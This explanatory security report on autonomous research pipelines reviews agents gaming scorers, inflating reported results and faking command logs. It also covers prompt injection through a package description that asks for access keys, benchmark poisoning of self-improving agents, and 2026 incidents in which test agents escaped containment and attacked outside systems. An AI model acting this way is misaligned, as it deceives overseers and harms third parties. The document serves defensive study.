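The trusted computing base contains the host machine, the operating system, the container software, and the system's own components for checking and recording runs. Zheng and colleagues trust the program that computes the score only inside its boundary and on inputs that have passed the checks. They use AI auditors to interpret events but keep them outside the trusted base, so an auditor can flag a run but cannot change its record. They do not claim that a valid score measures what people intended.

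The system checks seven conditions. The table applies them to the leaf pipeline and adds what Zheng and colleagues found when they considered running the evaluator in a separate environment:

| Condition | How the leaf pipeline could break it | Effect of a separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Protected information stays hidden from the agent | A readable folder contains the test labels | Removes most cases |
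| The agent cannot change what belongs to the evaluator | A script edits the evaluator or a library that it uses | Removes most cases |
| Only declared results reach the evaluator | The classifier's file also carries code | Removes most cases |
| The score comes from the evaluator itself | The harness reads the score from a file that the script can write | Removes most cases |
| Failures count as failures | The evaluator crashes and the harness keeps the script | None |
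| Nothing protected or left over reaches a later run | The error log shows the correct labels | Removes some cases |
| The test measures the intended task | The classifier recognises blue benches | None |

To find out which failures occur in practice, Zheng and colleagues assembled 456 records of agent runs from more than 31,000 public ones on three benchmarks. Three annotators reviewed each record and found reward hacking in 314 (69%), with 419 separate exploits in total.

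The 69% is a share of the records that the researchers selected and reviewed, so a laboratory can't use it to estimate how often agents cheat. The researchers selected only complete records and deliberately included exploits that people had elicited as well as ones that arose naturally. One benchmark supplied 383 of the 456 records. The 314 runs are about 1% of the full 31,000, which isn't a base rate either, because nobody reviewed the other runs in the same way.

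The records are more useful for showing how exploits develop. The median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through a run, after the agent had done legitimate work. Inspecting the workspace at the start can reveal an available exploit, but not whether the agent will use it.

Zheng and colleagues then considered six isolation mechanisms separately and worked out which recorded exploits each would have prevented. Running the evaluator in a separate environment was the most effective. For each of the first four conditions in the table, it would have closed the route in 82–95% of the exposed tasks. Hiding the evaluator's files until scoring began would have provided most of the same benefit for protected information. An account with few permissions would have closed about half of the routes to protected information and to the evaluator's files. Making the task's files read-only would have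 closed about a third of the routes to the evaluator's files.

The other two mechanisms, restricting privileged system operations and blocking the network, each removed about 2%. Most of the recorded exploits happened inside the test environment, where blocking the network has no effect. The leaf pipeline still needs its network blocked if planted text could cause a script to send out access keys.

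These percentages come from an analysis of past runs, which nobody repeated with the mechanisms switched on. An agent blocked from one route might have taken another, as the scripted attacks did in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment.

### Failures that survive isolation

None of the six mechanisms fixed fail-open handling, where the harness treats an error as a success. Suppose a script produces a damaged classifier file, the evaluator crashes, and the harness keeps the script because it received no failing score. Moving the evaluator to another machine would not change this. The harness needs a rule that a crash, a timeout or a missing score always counts as a failure, and a test for each case.

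A test that doesn't capture what the task is meant to require is harder to repair. Zheng and colleagues describe two exploits that earned full marks from a separate evaluator. In one, an agent had to prove a theorem, and its submission changed a setting that the evaluator's proof check depended on. The evaluator processed the submission exactly as instructed, but without the protection that setting normally provides. In the other, an agent that had to work out which customer records belonged together found the published answers and copied them. A different agent solved the same task from the records and got the same score.

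An evaluator that receives only the final file can't distinguish the last two cases. The laboratory also needs evidence of how the agent produced the file, preferably from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit it. Zheng and colleagues tested their system, which uses such evidence, on 144 runs. It reached a verdict on 126 and was right about 121 of those, or 96%. If the 18 runs without a verdict count as misses, the figure is 84%. The system never classified a deliberate exploit as clean, but it wrongly flagged 3 of 50 honest runs on tasks that had an open route. A language model given the transcript and result but not the outside evidence was right only 36% of the time.

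The full check costs $5–10 per run, mostly for the AI auditors. Checking all 200 leaf scripts would cost $1,000–2,000 a weekend, compared with $75–150 for the 15 scripts that the harness keeps. The automatic part uses no language model and takes less than two minutes, so the laboratory could run it on every script.

### Research agents with a visible scorer and a hidden one

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 38 tasks two scorers. One was in the agent's workspace, where the agent could run it and read its code. The other ran in an isolated container and recomputed the result on data the agent had never seen. Seventeen language models attempted the tasks with ordinary instructions to reach a passing score.

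The 17 models gamed the scorer in 30.5% of attempts at research tasks such as analysing an experiment, comparing methods or writing a report. On narrower tasks, such as speeding up an encryption program, the rate was 2.9%. Every model gamed at least three tasks. The researchers had built a weakness into each visible scorer, so these are not rates for everyday use. The rates also depend on labels assigned by a language model with help from automatic checks.

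In this set of tasks, the type of task explained much more of the variation in the rates than the choice of model did. A research task can give the agent control over the data processing, the evaluation and the report, while an encryption program either encrypts new data correctly or does not. A laboratory may therefore gain more from taking the evaluation out of the agent's control than from switching to another model.

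In one task, the agents had to write the evaluation of an existing model themselves. In a later part of the study, where the researchers permitted gaming, twelve of the language models reported a score of about 0.85 for a model that scored 0.46 on hidden data.

That part of the study also tested whether a hidden rerun catches false results. The rerun restored the original evaluator, applied the submission to unseen data, and checked for altered files, wrong behaviour or a large drop in the score. Of the 505 attempts the researchers had confirmed as reward hacking, 38 still passed. A rerun can miss an exploit that also raises the score on unseen data. In the leaf pipeline, a classifier that recognises the bench would also score well on hidden photographs from the same greenhouse.

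Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) reached a similar conclusion about programming tasks in *EvilGenie*. Withheld test cases only minimally improved the detection of reward hacking, while a language model judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases. Withheld data can still be useful because it often corrects an inflated score, even when it does not reveal how the agent inflated it.

Huang and colleagues recommend keeping protected data and scoring criteria outside the agent's control, preserving records of the work, and testing each important claim in a way that suits it. To test a claim that its classifier recognises disease, the laboratory could run it on photographs of leaves from another greenhouse, taken against a different background. A high score on those photographs would be evidence against the bench explanation, which repeating the original test could not provide.

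### Withholding the final test until the work is over

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build other agents that solve problems in mathematics, science and programming. They listed two threats: an agent might use forbidden models or extra computing quota, or it might gain access to the test answers. Each agent worked in one container, while a second held the answers and returned limited feedback on a development set. Evaluation on the test set required a secret that entered the agent's container only after development time ended.

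An AI auditor then read the records and the submitted code. It flagged five of the 117 runs (39 configurations, three runs each), or about 4%. According to Lu and colleagues, none of the five inflated its test score. In one flagged run, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.017 on the mathematics test, compared with 0.250 and 0.383 in its other two runs.

The number of flags depends on how well the auditor works, and there is little evidence on that. The auditor agreed with a person on all eight trials compared, but that would not be surprising even if the true rate of agreement were only about 70%. Seven of the trials contained clear violations, and the one clean trial is too few to estimate how often the auditor raises false alarms. The separation also has a weakness, because the container that holds the correct answers also runs the submitted program. The leaf pipeline can avoid this by sending the evaluator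 only a list of the classifier's predictions.

Withholding the test set also removes the upward bias that comes from selecting the best of many scores. The laboratory could use 1,000 of its 2,000 test photographs to score each cycle and save the others for Sunday night. If all 200 scripts had a true accuracy of 90% and their scores were independent, the winner would typically score about 92.6% on the first thousand. On the second thousand, it would score about 90%, with a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. This final score would be less precise than one from all 2,000 photographs, but selection would not have inflated it. The laboratory can do this only once with the same photographs. If it dislikes the final result and has the generator write more scripts, the second thousand become development data too.

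### The assumption that each control supports

A declaration for the leaf pipeline might contain the following assumptions about its score. If the laboratory lacks one of the controls, it should delete the corresponding assumption or list it as taken on trust.

| Control | Declared assumption that it supports | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The harness takes the score from an evaluator outside the workspace | No script can change how the pipeline computes or reports the score | Leaked labels, which leave the evaluator untouched |
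| The labels are on a machine that scripts cannot reach | The training code has not read the answers | The same answers are available elsewhere, or the model saw them in training |
| Only a list of answers crosses to the evaluator | Nothing that the generator wrote runs next to the labels | Answers obtained by a forbidden route |
| Crashes, timeouts and missing scores count as failures | Every script that the harness keeps has a valid score | A valid score on a weak test |
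| Part of the test set stays sealed until the work ends | The final score owes nothing to repeated selection | Someone reuses the sealed part |
| A recorder outside the sandbox logs file access and results | Staff can check afterwards how a script earned its score | The reviewer or AI auditor misreads the log |
| Staff add photographs from new sources and compare the results | The test measures the recognition of disease | Shortcuts that the new photographs share with the old ones |

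The controls in the first six rows also depend on the sandbox containing the code. When the labels or the evaluator are outside it, a score-seeking generator has an incentive to try to escape. Some of the real intrusions of 2026 began as attempts to do well on a test.

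## What if the model is honest but the material it reads is hostile?

The controls on the score address threats from the generator. Threats can also come from someone who has no account at the laboratory, never contacts its machines and may not know it exists. This adversary publishes something the pipeline will read, such as a code repository, a package, a paper's abstract, a benchmark, or a description of how an agent should use a tool.

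The adversary controls the full published text but can't change the model, the harness or the evaluator. The attack works only if the pipeline picks up the text and acts on it. Honesty doesn't prevent this, since an honest model may follow a planted instruction because it is trying to be thorough.

### One hostile text in the leaf pipeline

For example, the description of the package for adjusting photo brightness includes an instruction for AI agents to print the machine's access keys into the training log. In cycle 41, the generator looks for a way to correct uneven lighting, and its search tool returns this description.

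The text has now crossed the first trust boundary, from outside material to the generator. It has done no harm yet, because text in a prompt cannot open a file by itself.

The generator then writes a script that imports the package and prints the keys. When the harness accepts this script, the stranger's instruction crosses a second boundary and now appears to come from the generator. The script arrives the same way as those in the previous forty cycles, with no record that one line came from outside. A check could still stop the script before it runs, but after that only limits on what it can reach will help.

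If the sandbox contains the keys, they end up in the log. The log goes into the prompt for cycle 42, which the laboratory may send to an outside company that hosts the model. If someone publishes the log with the finished experiment a month later, whoever wrote the description can find the keys there.

A package can also do harm without influencing the model's decisions. Once a script imports it, the package author's code runs with the script's permissions, whether a model or a careful colleague chose the package. A fixed local copy protects the laboratory from later changes, but not from anything harmful already in the copied version. The declaration should therefore list hostile text and hostile packages separately.

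### The controls that NVIDIA derives from this threat

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published by NVIDIA's red team in January 2026, advises organisations whose developers use coding agents. It names indirect prompt injection as the primary threat and lists repositories, proposed code changes, project histories, files of standing instructions and responses from outside tools as possible sources. It also sets three mandatory controls.

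**Scripts may connect only to approved destinations.** A remote adversary needs a connection to receive stolen data or operate the machine. The red team also recommends restricting DNS, which translates site names into addresses, to trusted servers, because a program can smuggle data out in the names it looks up.

**The agent is not allowed to write files outside its workspace.** Some files elsewhere on a computer determine where programs send their data, and others run automatically, for instance when the user opens a terminal. If a script adds commands to a file that runs automatically, those commands can run later, outside the sandbox.

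**The agent is not allowed to write to configuration files, even inside the workspace.** Coding agents load instructions from these files, along with commands that run at certain moments, often outside the sandbox. An agent that obeys a planted sentence once could make it a permanent instruction by writing it to one of these files. Users cannot approve such a change when the agent asks, and have to edit the file by hand.

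The closed network limits what hostile text can do during the run in which the generator reads it, and the two restrictions on writing keep the text from having effects afterwards. The notes that the leaf harness loads into every prompt need the same protection as a configuration file. The laboratory could have the harness write these notes from the measured scores, but they would then leave out the generator's own observations.

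NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits. A check inside the agent's own software can inspect a command before it starts, but not the other programs that command launches, and attackers often use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one.

Blocking reads outside the workspace is only a recommended control, but a research group should treat it as mandatory too, because the hidden labels cause damage inside the pipeline as soon as a training script reads them. The lower ranking makes sense if the main worry is theft, since stolen data can't leave a closed network. The group also needs a different rule for unforeseen actions. The red team would let a person approve them case by case, but the leaf pipeline runs unattended, so it has to refuse them.

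### Assumptions that failed in coding tools

Several disclosures in 2026 showed what happens when software trusts files or decisions that an outsider could have influenced. Each involved a different assumption:

- According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, three coding agents assumed that a folder stayed safe once a user had approved it, even if someone later changed its configuration.
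- Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes four tools that took a user's trust in a folder as consent to start whatever programs its configuration named.
- According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Google's Gemini CLI assumed that folders needed no approval when it ran unattended.
- In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Elad Meged of Novee Security describes pipelines that assumed an earlier stage's approval or output was safe for the next stage.
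- Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, found tools that assumed programs outside the sandbox could safely read files the agent had written.
- AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* concerns two agents that relied on a model to judge which commands from a hostile repository were safe.

Many of these researchers have a commercial interest in the subject because they work for companies that sell security products or services. But the AI vendors have largely confirmed the behaviour and dispute only whether it is a flaw. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all closed Mindgard's reports without treating it as a vulnerability. Anthropic argued that trusting a folder includes trusting its future contents, and that users should rely on code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI worried that people would pay less attention to approval requests if there were more of them. Mindgard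 replied that this kind of configuration rarely changes, so there would be few extra requests.

The argument about approval requests matters less for an unattended pipeline, which may not make any. Adversa AI found that Claude Code skips its trust dialog when it runs on an automated build server. Google has changed Gemini CLI so that operators of unattended runs must explicitly mark a folder as trusted, but this doesn't make the folder any safer.

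Mindgard proposes that when a user approves a folder, the tool should store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents of the folder's configuration files. If the hash has changed at the next start, the tool would show the difference and ask for approval again. The leaf harness could make the same comparison before every cycle and stop if the files had changed.

Meged recommends tracing every path by which the agent's output, or anything else it can influence, reaches a later stage with different privileges. For the leaf pipeline, these paths include the log, the notes, and the file that holds the trained classifier. He wants the later stage to check again when it uses what it receives. A command that only reads a file may be harmless by itself, but it becomes a leak if the next stage publishes the result.

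Cohen and colleagues' findings support NVIDIA's rule about configuration files. In almost every case, something outside the sandbox later ran or trusted a file that the agent had been allowed to write, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox. The developers of Cursor and Codex fixed the problems reported to them. Google accepted two reports about its Antigravity tool as valid but downgraded them because it considered the flaws hard to exploit.

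Researchers disagree about what the AI Now finding means for using agents on untrusted code. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov, who reported it, see it as undermining the case for using them in defensive security work. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, agrees that training cannot remove the weakness, but he attributes the danger to a particular design in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems. The leaf laboratory could avoid that design by having a separate model with no permissions read web pages. If that model could pass on only package names from an approved list, the planted sentence would never reach the generator.

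### AutoTrace: protecting the result

NVIDIA's guidance does not cover inaccurate or manipulated output, which it leaves to the user. This is reasonable when a developer reads the code before using it. But in a research pipeline, the output is the purpose of the work, and the harness may be the next to use it.

Suppose a planted abstract claims that a certain colour correction makes leaf photographs easier to classify, but the correction erases the yellow spots of one disease. The generator applies it without contacting anyone or writing outside its workspace. All three mandatory controls work as intended, but the classifier can no longer recognise the disease.

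*AutoTrace* (Zibaeirad, Vieira and Zimmermann, 2026) treats its system's result as the asset to protect. The system starts from a code change that fixed a security flaw and looks for the statement where the flaw did its damage, which may be several function calls away from the fix. AI agents read the code and decide where to search. The adversary is whoever wrote the repository. That person controls the code, the comments and the fix itself, and may choose names that read like instructions to a model.

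The trusted computing base consists of the harness, a set of fixed checks, and Joern, a program that turns source code into a graph showing how values and calls connect its statements. The model stays outside. It can propose a statement, but the proposal has to pass two checks:

1. The graph must contain a path by which the relevant value reaches the statement, or show that the value controls a loop or condition around it.
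2. The statement must fit the chain of calls that leads back to the repaired function.

Another AI agent then reviews ambiguous proposals. It can reject a proposal that passed the checks, but cannot rescue one that failed.

A planted comment might therefore send the search in the wrong direction or lead the reviewer to reject a correct answer, but it can't get a statement into the report without evidence from the graph. This holds even if the laboratory doesn't detect the injection. But the evidence requirement doesn't protect against an adversary who wants a flaw overlooked, because that adversary succeeds if the system reports nothing. The adversary might also steer the agents towards a statement that passes the checks but is not the cause.

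AutoTrace reported at least one statement for 603 of 744 real vulnerabilities. For about 558 (75.0% of the 744), its answers included a statement that experts had marked. In roughly 45 cases, a reported statement passed the checks but did not match the experts' answer, perhaps sometimes because the experts had marked a consequence instead of the cause. The evaluation covered accuracy and cost but did not include planted instructions, so the argument that AutoTrace resists injection is based on its design.

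The untrusted model still seems to contribute a lot. On 43 of the harder cases, AutoTrace found the exact statement in 18.6%, compared with 4.7% when a fixed search procedure replaced the model. Zibaeirad and colleagues treat this comparison as only a rough indication because the two versions used different models for verification.

A passed AutoTrace check guarantees only that a connection exists in Joern's graph, which may differ from what the program does when it runs. In 80 cases, the graph did not extend to the relevant code, or an unexpanded macro (an abbreviation that the compiler replaces with other code) hid it. AutoTrace's threat model excludes attacks on Joern, but Joern builds the graph from source code that the adversary wrote. A repository author who knows Joern's weaknesses could write code that it represents badly.

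The checks also have an exception for flaws in which a program never releases memory or another resource, because no path in the graph can prove that a statement is missing. For these flaws, AutoTrace waives the first check and relies mainly on the reviewing agent, which makes the model part of the trusted base. About 41 of the 360 ambiguous proposals were of this type, and the agent accepted 356 of all 360.

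The leaf pipeline could divide the work the same way, letting a model veto scripts but admitting them only on an evaluator's score. The guarantee would depend on the test photographs, so if they include too few cases of the disease with yellow spots, the bad colour correction could still get through.

### Benchmarks that change the agent

In AutoTrace, a hostile repository cannot change the agents' instructions for the next job. Systems that rewrite their own prompts and tools after each round of tests lack this protection. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (September 2026) tested whether a hostile benchmark could teach such systems to write insecure code. The attacker controlled the benchmark and its scoring, but not the agent, the harness or the model. Each system started with a clean agent.

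The main benchmark had five tasks that involved fetching a web page securely. Programs normally check a site's certificate to confirm that the site is genuine. Without this check, someone on the network can read or change the data exchanged. The benchmark's servers presented certificates that no recognised authority had signed, so a program could pass only by switching the check off. Switching it off can be legitimate for an internal server, which makes the poisoning hard to spot. A clean version of the benchmark differed only in having valid certificates.

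After several rounds of self-modification, the researchers gave the resulting agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, on public sites with valid certificates. They tested three systems:

- **Hyperagents** rewrites its own instructions. In both poisoned runs, the final agent switched off the check in 30 of 30 solutions.
- **The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA)** also rewrites its instructions, but three AI reviewers examine every change. All three poisoned runs, with two different models, ended with 30 of 30 insecure solutions.
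- **The Darwin Gödel Machine** writes new tools for itself. The attack did not work until the researchers changed one of its prompts, which had discouraged improvements specific to one task. Both runs with the model Qwen3.5-397B then ended with 30 of 30 insecure solutions, while runs with two other models ended with none.

Agents trained on the clean benchmark never switched off the check. The result for the Darwin Gödel Machine shows what a version with a changed prompt would do, but the attacker, as defined, cannot change the prompt. The original prompt gave some protection, although the system's developers wrote it to prevent over-specialisation rather than for security.

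To measure persistence, the researchers took one contaminated agent from each system and let it modify itself for several more generations on one of four benchmarks. They then repeated the ordinary tasks. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions were insecure.

| Benchmark used afterwards | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered prompt) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned one, for comparison | 29 | 30 | 29 |
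| Its clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with an added certificate task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One written to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark gave the agents no reason to change, because code that skips the certificate check works just as well when the certificate is valid. The general security benchmark also failed, because its added task did not mention a secure connection. The agents often solved that task without using the contaminated tool or instruction, so they could pass while remaining insecure elsewhere.

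Only the benchmark written to test for this flaw made a large difference, and a laboratory could not write one without knowing what the poison was. Even with that benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a version limited to servers with self-signed certificates, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept the insecure tool alongside a new, safe one.

Not every flaw spread this well. A back door that revealed confidential data in response to a keyword mostly failed, because the models treated it as a peculiarity of one data source. An attack that taught agents to skip the signature check on login tokens produced insecure code in 15 to 43 of 48 solutions, depending on the system. Attacks seem to work best when they encourage a shortcut that the model already knows. The experiments included only one or two runs per condition. The benchmarks also contained only poisoned tasks,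 so nobody yet knows whether a few such tasks hidden among hundreds would be enough to spread a flaw.

AI review was unreliable here because the reviewers also considered the score. SICA's reviewers approved the harmful changes. In one run, the agent called its instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a fix, but the instruction remained. In another experiment, the researchers added a reviewer dedicated solely to security. It approved the first harmful change because the agent would otherwise fail the tests, then required a safer version in the next generation. A fixed rule that vetoes insecure changes would prevent the score from influencing whether they are approved.

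In these experiments, a manipulable generator became compromised even though nobody altered the model's weights or broke into the system. Removing the hostile benchmark no longer restored normal behaviour. If it had kept a copy, a laboratory could go back to the original agent, which wrote no insecure code in the tests. To know how far back to go, it would also need a record of which benchmarks had shaped each later version.

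Thompson, whose altered compiler kept reinserting its own back door, suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote a program than a claim that the program is clean. That advice is harder to apply when an agent wrote its own latest version. That version depends on the original agent, the model, and every benchmark that influenced which changes were kept. The people who wrote those benchmarks are therefore part of the trusted computing base, even if they have never seen the agent's code.

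Reviewers have one advantage over readers of Thompson's clean source code, because the harmful instructions and tools in these agents were in readable text. A person comparing two versions could have found them, and an ordinary security scanner would probably have flagged the disabled check.

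## What happens when a stated assumption proves false?

In the two weeks from July 21, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents in their own tests had acted against outside people or systems. The tests measured hacking skill, so the models ran without the filters that normally block hacking. Safety therefore depended on assumptions about what the agents could reach and what they would do with it. The cases can be compared by what the organisation assumed, what made the assumption false, who noticed, and what changed. The same comparison applies to an older case, the Ray computing framework, whose developers left the most important assumption for other people to maintain.

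### OpenAI's package store

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", secret text that proves it succeeded. Each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access. To install software, it used Artifactory, an internal store that obtained packages for the agents.

OpenAI assumed that the package store would only supply packages and that agents in different containers would work separately. Both assumptions proved false. The store had unknown flaws that let agents reach outside addresses through it. Agents could also leave notes for one another in the store because OpenAI had set up many workloads to share one login, and they built their first message board without exploiting any flaw. A review of the settings could have found the shared login, but not the unknown flaws.

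Staff and monitoring tools noticed parts of the problem several times:

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| June 27 | A monitor flagged scanning of the internal network; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that used the store as a message board and a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
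| July 5 | The store had crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator rights | OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared login and blocked the flaws it had found; cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | An alert led responders to credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

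By June 27, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, responders had evidence that the isolation was failing. Their decision is easier to understand because a hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. A responder who has only the alert must judge whether the activity is unusual. If the responder also has a declaration that agents cannot use the store to reach other systems, they can see that a condition of the run no longer holds.

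The early July repair addressed the flaws responders had found, but OpenAI still relied on the store to keep agents off the internet. Shortly after midnight on July 8, within about a day of the restart, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt store. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet see the significance of the agents' communication, and that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

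### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that they apparently attacked more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

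Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way, and they attacked another company partly to get around this check. OpenAI had not built such a check, so according to METR the agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had.

If METR is right, hiding the answers would not have removed the motive. The agents also wanted the evaluator's design, so a declaration should list that design as an asset and specify what the generator knows about it. METR's account is limited because OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information, and because the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI models that they call often unreliable. But the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts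 that included the agents' reasoning.

Impossible tasks also contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to appear there as a solved one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of impossibility, because hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and longer runs were more likely to lead to the board.

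The two accounts also differ on the logs. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which the recorded command or its output was faked. All the examples METR saw were small tests, but they weaken the case for relying on a recorder outside the sandbox, because it will store false output if an agent has replaced the software that carries out its commands. The leaf laboratory would need a second source, such as file and network activity measured on the host.

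### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the store from these research workloads and required them to run in small virtual machines. It now bars high-risk workloads from indirect as well as direct internet access, and puts separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster. The new design assumes that any workload, service or machine could be compromised. OpenAI also advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or is limited by human attention.

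OpenAI has also extended automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to research workloads. It estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the June 27 alert had also reached people, and they let the run continue. The rule for responding to alerts may therefore be the more relevant change. OpenAI expects on-call teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, responders would have been expected to pause the run on June 27, because they had confirmed what the agents were doing.

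### Anthropic's open network

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, which involved three models and three outside organisations. All took place in or through test environments run by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for Anthropic.

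Anthropic assumed that these environments had no internet connection, and Claude's prompt stated this as fact. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open and neither had noticed, so no agent had to break out of its environment to reach the internet.

The false statement in the prompt also affected how Claude interpreted what it found. Mythos 5 reasoned at one point that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, yet continued. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken into a company's application. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three uncontrolled incidents.

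The earliest incidents occurred in April, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity either. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic concludes that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It lacked clear limits in the prompt, a procedure to confirm that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run.

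The monitoring gap is notable because Anthropic had been working hard on security since April. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it monitored its internal coding agents. But it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It watched some high-risk tests live but usually just had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

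Sampling is a weak way to find rare failures. If six runs are bad and a reviewer recognises every bad run they read, reading a random 1% of all runs gives them about a 6% chance of finding at least one. Reading 10% raises that chance to about 47%.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. On July 30 it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. By August 31 it described them as both. It named two alignment problems. The models interpreted evidence in a way that let them continue, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A laboratory that accepted only the earlier explanation would close the network but leave its assumptions about the model unchanged.

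Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models until its partners committed to new rules. Inside the company, a classifier now looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent internal tests found no escapes from Anthropic's own sandboxes, but found several configuration mistakes that models had used.

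### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the agents needed to download tools, and the institute wanted to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It ran seven models 122 times in total on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project.

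AISI had assumed that agents would not direct their internet access at real people, and thought that models with alignment training might not need explicit instructions not to. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

The models differed widely. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are rough, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity and later agents reused accounts left by an earlier one. Even so, the differences show that a laboratory can infer little about one model from the good behaviour of another.

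In some runs, a faulty prompt made this behaviour worse by leading the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. A maintainer of the software project, who was outside AISI, had rejected the malicious code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm but concedes that several cases came close to causing it.

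In *Incident Report*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) was most surprised that AISI had not restricted the network at all, and considered the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were off. AISI replies in effect that such settings have been common in tests of frontier models, and that all its other evaluations already used fine-grained network controls. Its virtual machines separated the agents from its own systems, and no agent tried to break out. However, the design did not protect other people's systems from the agents. A declaration that listed those systems as an asset would have exposed this gap.

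AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is adding live monitoring, checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and fine-grained network controls for its cyber tests. It also recommends that designers assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit.

### Ray and the assumption that users had to maintain

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a computation, such as training a model, over many machines. Anyone who can reach its control services can run any code on those machines. The threat model in an older version of Ray's *Security* required a secure network without public-facing ports but conceded that such a network was "not always feasible". In the current version, the developers expect a safe network and trusted code, and make users and platform providers responsible for both.

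In 2023, security researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale, the company behind the framework, fixed four but left the fifth, the lack of a login. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that Ray is designed to run code for anyone who can reach it, so an unauthenticated request allows nothing beyond what the design already permits. The company also feared that users would trust a login too much and neglect their network security, though it promised to add one as an extra layer of protection.

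Many Ray users had not kept their networks closed. TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* reports the security company Oligo's claim that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers, and Anyscale's response that it had received no reports of exploitation. In *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, from early 2024, Anyscale acknowledges that Oligo contacted it with evidence of attacks, which it attributes to misconfigured installations. Positive Technologies' *PT-2023-8933* (2023), a vulnerability database entry last updated in December 2025, uses the name ShadowRay and reports that attackers have also built a self-spreading botnet (a network of hijacked machines).

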